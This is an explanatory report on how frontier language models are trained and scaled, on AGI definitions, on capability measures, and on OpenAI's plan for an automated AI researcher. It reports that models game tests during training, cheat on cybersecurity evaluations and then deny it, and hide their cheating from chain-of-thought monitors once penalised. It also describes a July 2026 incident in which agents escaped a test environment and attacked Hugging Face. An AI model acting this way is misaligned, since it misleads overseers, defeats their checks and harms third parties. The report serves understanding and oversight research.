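# AI research directions and developers' plans for future systems

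## How today's leading models are built and what developers mean by AGI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Almost all are large language models, which are neural networks whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. A computer tunes these parameters on text, program code, images and other data. A single model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and prove a theorem. Developers of frontier models have published plans for far more capable systems, including AI that carries out AI research on its own and AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Their plans differ a good deal, but the developers start from the same way of building models and expect more computing power and better algorithms to keep improving them.

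In early December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google DeepMind (the Gemini 4 family). The lead changes often. Fable 5.2 has just overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon on an index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) also train large models, as do Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Several of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

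### From raw text to a working agent

The first stage is pretraining. Software splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the text, adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. This same process teaches the model facts and grammar, because they help with prediction. Predicting the token after "The capital of Mongolia is" requires knowing a fact, and predicting the next line of a working program requires some grasp of what the program does.

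The average loss, L, measures how well the model predicts. For a text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with the sum running from t = 1 to t = T.

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token at position t, given everything before it, and L is the average of the negative logarithm of p over the whole text. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0. One that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Perplexity, which OpenAI has proposed as a yardstick for pacing AI development, is e raised to the power L, so it gives the same information on another scale. Two models' losses are directly comparable only on the same test text split into the same tokens, which makes comparison difficult because developers split text differently.

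A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training is everything done to fix this. Developers usually first train the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

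Loss figures that OpenAI published in late 2026 partly show how much of recent progress came from each stage of training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, and pretraining began to improve again only with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

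Much of the strength of reasoning models comes from test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a question. The model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. A developer can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the best. Both methods leave the model's parameters unchanged, and the user pays more per answer. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that several measures of progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. It adds that these measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so the speed-up may be less general than it looks.

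The last step is to let the model act. An agent is a model plus a program, called a scaffold, that gives it tools such as a browser or a command line. The model receives a goal and writes a command. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next one, and this repeats until the model finishes or hits a limit. Agents can also direct other agents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and the task of designing an operating system, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. The resulting system boots on a laptop and has its own windows, drivers and file storage. Anthropic chose this demonstration, so it suggests what the model can do at its best but gives little indication of its typical performance.

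### Scaling laws and effective compute

Developers spend billions on larger training runs because loss falls predictably as training compute grows. The relationship is close to a power law:

L(C) = a × C^(−α),

where C is the compute used in training and a and α are constants that researchers fit to past runs. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), put α at about 0.05 for compute spent in the best way. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Take a model with a loss of 2.00. Ten times the compute brings it to 1.78, a hundred times to 1.59, and a thousand times to 1.42. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and buys slightly less, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Later versions of the law add a constant for the part of any text that no model could predict,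 which makes the returns shrink faster still.

Loss is only a proxy for what people want from a model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began to appear once it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. But thezvi objects that everything else about the models was improving too, so the lower loss may not have been the cause. Abilities can evidently change abruptly while loss falls smoothly, and the scaling law doesn't predict which abilities will change or when.

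Hardware is only part of the input. If a better algorithm halves the compute that a task needs, the effect is as if the developer had doubled its chips, and effective compute counts both. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, estimate its growth from three yearly factors. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending on them grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms need about a third as much compute for the same result. Multiplied together:

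1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10, one order of magnitude a year.

The hardware figure is the most reliable of the three, because hardware has improved fairly steadily for six decades. The spending figure describes the past decade well but could change with investors' mood. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply to 4.5. At a cautious rate of 4 a year, a computing job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The algorithmic figure is the hardest to estimate. The factor of 3 comes from image recognition, measured from 2012 onwards. Studies of language models give similar or higher rates over shorter periods, one recent estimate is 6, and the leading developers publish little about their own rates. Using 6 instead of 3 raises the product of all three factors to 22.5, and after five years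 the results under the two assumptions differ by a factor of 32.

Genewein and colleagues place tenfold annual growth in effective compute towards the low end of published estimates. At that rate, effective compute would reach roughly a thousand times today's level by the end of the decade. They are much less sure what this would achieve, and leave open whether ability would grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between. In the worked example above, putting all of one year's tenfold growth into pretraining produces one 11% step.

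### Three definitions and what they do to a date

Developers often tie their plans to the year in which they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Their exact definitions differ. OpenAI's is in its 2018 charter. Anthropic mostly avoids the term and uses "powerful AI", which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. For Google DeepMind, Genewein and colleagues define both AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI).

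| Developer and term | Whom the system must match or beat | At what | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AGI | Humans, with no skill level given | Most economically valuable work | Highly autonomous |
| Anthropic, "powerful AI" | A Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, programming and writing | Works alone for hours, days or weeks through a computer; can run as millions of copies, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed |
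| Google DeepMind, AGI | The median person | Most cognitive tasks | None |
| Google DeepMind, ASI | Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Needs a tenth of the time or less |

The experts in the last row can use only the technology available in 2010. Genewein and colleagues note that without this limit, people could in theory match any superintelligence by first building one. Their definition also excludes systems that can do only one thing, such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go.

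Companies that forecast AGI by the same year may therefore be predicting different things. Google DeepMind's definition sets the lowest bar, since the median person cannot do research in biology or write an operating system. Anthropic's powerful AI would have to do such things as well as the best people alive, so forecasting it by a given year is a far bolder claim than forecasting Google DeepMind's AGI by the same year. OpenAI's definition is the hardest to compare with the others. Read literally, "economically valuable work" includes nursing, cooking and laying bricks, so the date would depend on progress in robotics. If the phrase covers only work done at a computer, the date could come years sooner. The threshold may also change, because the price of work tends to fall when machines can do it cheaply, and that work then makes up less of the total economic value.

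Another difficulty is that AI does not progress through human skill levels in order. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things because current models already are. Their examples of recent work by AI include a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, and the translation of 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. The median person could do neither, but Google DeepMind's definition of AGI depends on whether the same models match that person at most other cognitive work.

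### Where systems stand

The most quoted measure of progress is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an agent six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

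P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

METR put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, one of the best models in April 2025, at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, using a new, harder set of tasks. The shorter doubling time means growth of about ten times a year, compared with about 3.3 times at the earlier pace.

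A horizon of 27 hours refers to tasks that take people 27 hours. Agents usually finish much faster, so it does not mean that the model works unattended for that long. It also does not mean that the model can do half of everything a person does in 27 hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks close to that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR explains that the human times come from people new to the task, so they resemble those of a freelancer on the first day, and an employee who knows the project would be quicker. The tasks behind the main chart also have clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

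The absolute numbers are also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the human completion times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reading of 27 hours could mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours. The trend deserves more trust than any single point on it, but the doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test that.

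For its update, METR also tested models on work that calls for judgment, and they did worse on it. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Companies' internal figures suggest the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a horizon of a few hours on everyday work, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the gap as evidence that the charts badly overstate what AI can do. He is right that METR's number is not a forecast of what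 an agent will finish at the office, but the two figures come from different tasks and different mixes of models. AI performance on messy work lags behind performance on tidy work, but it is also improving quickly. OpenAI's figure for the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks to avoid relying on any one narrow test. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best explain all the scores together. This allows it to compare models that have no benchmarks in common, and to keep measuring progress after the easier benchmarks top out. The units are arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best,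 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly the same a few days later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the newest models are ahead of that trend.

The index favours questions with a definite answer because the benchmarks it combines do. Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organisation. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

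## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and longer reasoning

Models have improved fastest on questions with definite answers, partly because developers train them on such questions. The method, reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, requires problems, a program that checks the answers, and a lot of computing power. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 how well it works, but OpenAI did not publish its training recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), and much of the open research since builds on it.

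DeepSeek trained two models, R1-Zero and R1, each starting from a base model that had only been through pretraining. R1-Zero learned by RL alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1, which also went through other training stages, reached 79.8%, about level with o1. That was the frontier in early 2025, but leading models have since moved from school contests to proving open conjectures.

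### How a model learns from a group of answers

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats one cycle thousands of times:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. It picks tokens partly at random, so the answers differ. DeepSeek used 16 answers per question.
2. A program scores each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one and awards 1 or 0. For code, it runs the submission against tests.
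3. The training software subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one become less probable.

As a formula, the advantage of answer i, with score rᵢ, is

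Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

If the model writes eight answers and two are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training therefore raises the probability of each right answer strongly and lowers that of each wrong answer weakly. With six right answers out of eight, the values would be +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one, so in both cases the rarer result has the larger effect per answer.

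If all eight answers to a question are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the question despite the computing power used, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, drop such questions from each update. Very hard questions nearly always produce only wrong answers. If the model solves a question one time in a hundred, a group of 16 answers has only a 15% chance of containing a success, and at one time in a thousand the chance is 1.6%. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared training sets of different difficulty, with the same number of sampled answers for each. Questions of medium difficulty gave the best average results on five mathematics benchmarks.

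The full objective also limits how far each update can go:

J = (1/G) × Σ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × KL.

G is the number of answers in the group, and ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function holds that ratio within a range, so once a good answer has become 1 + ε times as probable, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this drift. DeepSeek set β at only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could change a great deal over the run.

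An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the score, and that network is usually about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, which saves memory and computing. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour per chip and excluding pretraining.

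### Longer reasoning and more attempts

The scoring program checks the final answer and the layout, not the reasoning between them. Yet R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. This is probably because some sampled answers happen to include a check or a second approach. On hard questions those answers are right more often, so they get positive advantages and training makes such steps more common. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

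DeepSeek emphasized an "aha moment" in training, when the model began to write "wait" and rethink its approach. The word became common only after training step 8,000. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and it attributes a jump in length and accuracy at that point to the change. The longer limit may also explain part of the "aha moment".

A trained model partly adjusts its test-time compute to the difficulty of the question. R1 writes more on hard questions than on easy ones, though it still overthinks some easy ones. For parallel attempts, researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k attempts is right. If every attempt had the same, independent chance p of success, then

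pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and a model that is right 10% of the time would solve 81% of questions within 16 attempts. Real gains are much smaller. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a small base model, with 4 billion parameters, on 120 AIME problems. It was right 10% of the time, but 16 attempts solved only 30% of the problems. Some problems were easy for the model and others nearly hopeless, and repetition does little for the hopeless ones.

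Extra attempts help a user only if the user can select the right one. When answers are numbers, a majority vote often works, though it fails when the most common answer is wrong. Voting lifted R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. For code, a programmer can keep whichever version passes the tests. Essays have no test suite or majority answer, so a person or another model has to judge which one is best.

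### New abilities or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions across several model families and algorithms. The RL versions did better on a single attempt. With enough attempts, the base models caught up and solved some problems that the RL versions no longer solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already contained all the RL models' reasoning paths.

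*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same in a small test of 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the tokens responsible for RL's accuracy gains. They let the base model write each answer, but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. RL had raised accuracy on the AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the substitutions recovered 90.5% of that gain, with a confidence interval of 77% to 109%. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35% of the gain.

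This fits the view that RL adds little, but another of their tests complicates that view. If RL only made probable answers more probable, mathematically adjusting the base model's probabilities in the same way should produce the same gain, but it gave no consistent gain on the AIME problems. RL seems to change a small number of decisions where the base model's first choice would have done worse.

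The argument that RL creates new abilities relies on how small improvements combine. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes a model more reliable on sub-tasks it can already solve, which allows it to build long solutions that the base model did not produce. For example, a base model that gets each step right 50% of the time would complete a ten-step problem about 0.1% of the time. If RL raises its reliability to 90% per step, it would complete the problem about 35% of the time. The base model can already do each step some of the time, but it would probably fail the whole problem even with 64 attempts.

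*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tracked features, which are patterns of internal activity linked to particular behaviours. It identified 13 reasoning features that were missing early in RL and clearly present by the end. This shows that the model changed internally during RL, but not that the base model was unable to solve the same problems some other way.

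Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. A base model gives almost any text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would write almost any proof. But for a user, a rise from one success in a thousand attempts to one in two is a new ability, whatever happened inside the model. The test is also imperfect because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so over hundreds of attempts some successes will be lucky guesses.

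Standard RL cannot reinforce a solution that the model never produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of questions can overcome this limit. Longer training may help too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* continued a run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have levelled off, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Most of this evidence comes from much shorter RL runs on models far smaller than frontier ones, so we can infer little from it about how far OpenAI's or Anthropic's RL can go.

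### What more RL compute buys

At first, RL used little compute compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues note that R1-Zero's RL run took about 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3.

To find out what such increases buy, Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from training, and it followed an S-shaped curve:

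R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 0.20 with a ceiling of 0.61 and B is 1, its pass rate is 0.41 at C_mid, 0.57 at ten times that compute, and almost 0.61 at a hundred times. The second tenfold increase raises the pass rate by about a fifth as much as the first.

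Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the curve's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Many popular tricks only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner.

Other researchers describe the returns with power laws like those for pretraining. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained 63 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and fitted a power law to the results. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and training settings for a given RL budget also follow power laws. Power laws and S-shaped curves can look alike over the middle of a run but diverge at high compute,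 the range that matters for developers' plans. Khatri and colleagues found the S-shaped curve the more reliable fit. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so some levelling off is inevitable on any fixed set of problems, though harder problems and better base models start a new curve.

The budget also limits growth in RL compute. Developers could raise it quickly at first because it was such a small part of the total. R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. One tenfold increase would bring that to 37.5%, and a second would bring it to 3.75 times the pretraining compute. The leading companies don't publish their current shares, but growth on that scale soon requires a larger total budget.

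### Agents and work that is hard to grade

The same training cycle works when an "answer" is a long series of actions. An agent gets a faulty program and a set of tests, edits files and runs commands, and earns a reward if the tests pass at the end. DeepSeek included 8,000 such bug-fixing problems in R1's training data, but running the tests was slow, which limited how much RL it could do on software. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems on a standard software benchmark, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek's earlier V3 model.

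Long tasks also give less information per unit of compute. In GRPO, one score at the end determines the advantage of every token in the run, including tokens in wasted or mistaken steps. Averaging out the resulting noise takes many runs. Learning from open-ended experience after release would be even harder, because everyday work rarely comes with an automatic score.

Training agents also creates a security problem, because they practise using real tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains frontier models on computers with no live internet connection. OpenAI tightened these controls after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

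No program can check a piece of writing or general advice, so developers often train a second model to judge it. DeepSeek had its V3 model compare pairs of answers, kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, and trained a reward model to predict which answer V3 would prefer. DeepSeek used this reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage, because R1 learned to exploit it. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while the model's results in programming contests fell. Even mathematical proofs were too hard to grade for R1's training data, though a computer can check proofs written in a formal language.

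Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to other work. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites research in which RL on mathematics transferred to other subjects better than training on worked examples did, but also research in which the transfer was uneven. Uneven transfer would help explain why the models METR tested did worse on work that calls for judgment.

### Gaming the checker

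Automatic checkers have loopholes too. If one of the two successful answers in the earlier example had tricked the tests, it would still get an advantage of +1.73, and training would make the trick more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI caught a model doing it during training. In one case, instead of the complex function it was supposed to write, the model wrote one that always returned "true", which was all the tests required. In another, it replaced a data-analysis library with an empty imitation, changing 19 files until the tests passed. Two such tricks spread through nearly all the training environments before staff fixed the loopholes.

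Models can continue to cheat on tasks after training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online and others probed the scoring software. When AISI asked the models about it, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI describes its cheating rates as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases. More capable models did not cheat more, and AISI attributes the differences mainly to how developers trained the models. That suggests developers can reduce cheating, though a stronger model that does cheat may do so more subtly.

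In the 2025 study, OpenAI caught much of the cheating by reading the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering. The model had sometimes written "Let's hack". When OpenAI penalised such thoughts, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. OpenAI now aims not to score the chain of thought during RL, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally scored it for several models. It found no clear harm, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

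### Unwritten reasoning

Some of a model's reasoning takes place in its internal computation before each token and does not appear in the text. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When R1 used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only 39% of the time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several rival companies and institutes, called readable reasoning an opportunity for safety and warned that it might not last.

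Models can now do much more without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 correctly answered half the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models could answer at this rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest a much faster rise. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the model solved, without written reasoning, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got past about six minutes. The two sets of tests differ, so the figures don't form a single trend.

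OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, traces the change to several stages of training. Better text prediction in the base model and some changes to the network's design improve unwritten reasoning. RL and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to get harder as models improve. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently made one of these design changes, altering its models so that they can compute for longer before each token.

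AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. If this continues, developers will find it harder to tell whether a model solved a task honestly or found a loophole, and to work out afterwards why an agent did something harmful. They would have to rely more on models' actions and on research into their internal activity.

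Further training may be able to reverse some of the loss in monitorability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less readable, and monitoring improved in all three.

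## OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher

OpenAI wants to turn the agents its researchers already use for programming into an automated AI researcher, a system that carries out AI research. Such a system would help build its successor, which could help build the next one, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). In "full" RSI, an AI would design and develop its successor autonomously. OpenAI's target date has been March 2028 since it first announced one, but its description of what should exist by then has changed.

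### How the wording changed

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, presented plans for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described the planned researcher as fully autonomous and able to run its own research projects. Pachocki expected to get there through continued scaling, particularly of test-time compute. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* put existing systems at 80% of the way to an AI researcher. It is unclear what that percentage measures, and the remaining 20% could easily take longer than the first 80%.

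OpenAI's ambition was still growing in March 2026, when Pachocki spoke of "a whole research lab in a data center". Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the 2028 system would consist of many agents working together.

OpenAI's tone changed in June, when Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction of our research" in tandem with OpenAI's own researchers. They added that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and called that future unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder, in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, interpreted this as a retreat from full autonomy by 2028, and left open whether the reasons were technical or social.

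OpenAI's September report on its research supports only part of that reading. OpenAI kept the March 2028 target and reported "strong progress" towards it. But the system it now describes would "work under human supervision", which is well short of full autonomy. The retreat may also look larger than it is because The Decoder's own summary of the October presentation used stronger words than OpenAI has used since.

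The June wording is also easier to satisfy. "A significant fraction of our research" could be measured in lines of code, hours of work or important ideas, and OpenAI's agents may already have reached it by some of these measures. The term "automated researcher" suggests a more capable system. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, expects it to set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI has defined the intern in one sentence but has given no comparable test for the researcher, so it will have a lot of freedom to declare success in 2028.

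OpenAI's statements about RSI are harder to reconcile. In *An Alien Mind*, published on the same day as the September report, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI steers its research towards RSI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. In November OpenAI wrote that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". Both can be true if OpenAI wants AI to do a growing share of the research while people stay involved. Pachocki considers keeping people involved the hard part and lists finding ways to do it among OpenAI's goals, so OpenAI has yet to solve this problem. By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders were also proposing shared limits on the capabilities of companies' AI systems.

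### The safety layers

The October 2025 presentation came with a safety plan in five layers:

1. Value alignment: the AI holds good principles and applies them sensibly when its instructions are unclear or conflict.
2. Goal alignment: the AI tries to do what people have asked of it.
3. Reliability: the AI behaves predictably and recognises when it is unsure.
4. Adversarial robustness: the AI withstands deliberate attempts to trick it.
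5. Systemic safety: protections around the AI, such as security and limits on access, work even if the AI misbehaves.

Pachocki considers value alignment most important in the long term. An automated researcher would often face situations that its training didn't cover, and nobody could write an instruction for each of them.

He describes two ways of training for it, each with a known weakness. The first rewards good behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, they followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were plainly out of bounds. The second method instils good behaviour through the text a model learns from, for instance with specially written training data. Heavy training on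 very hard goals can then undo that behaviour, because the model learns to distort well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever earns the reward.

OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the model's chain of thought to check whether either method has worked. The October plan therefore left parts of that reasoning unsupervised, so that training would not teach the model to disguise it. OpenAI had already hidden its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good.

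By September 2026, Pachocki was writing that OpenAI could rely on this check less and less. Models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down and at controlling what they write. Agents' reasoning is also now mixed with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it can no longer leave the reasoning fully unsupervised. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. The March 2028 date could therefore slip even if the necessary abilities arrive on time. OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks that summer.

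### Whether OpenAI has its research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first target on schedule. It defines an intern as a system that handles clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition sets no success rate, and "human direction" could mean one instruction at the start or constant correction. Earlier accounts described a more demanding target. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the intern should significantly accelerate research, and Heaven described it in March 2026 as autonomous.

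The most quoted figure in the September report is that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight human hours, including the time of subagents that other agents start. The figure measures only how long agents ran, although Kahn calls it three days of research output. Eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent finding an important bug. The figure does show how quickly researchers have taken up agents, since total agent time was below total human time until June.

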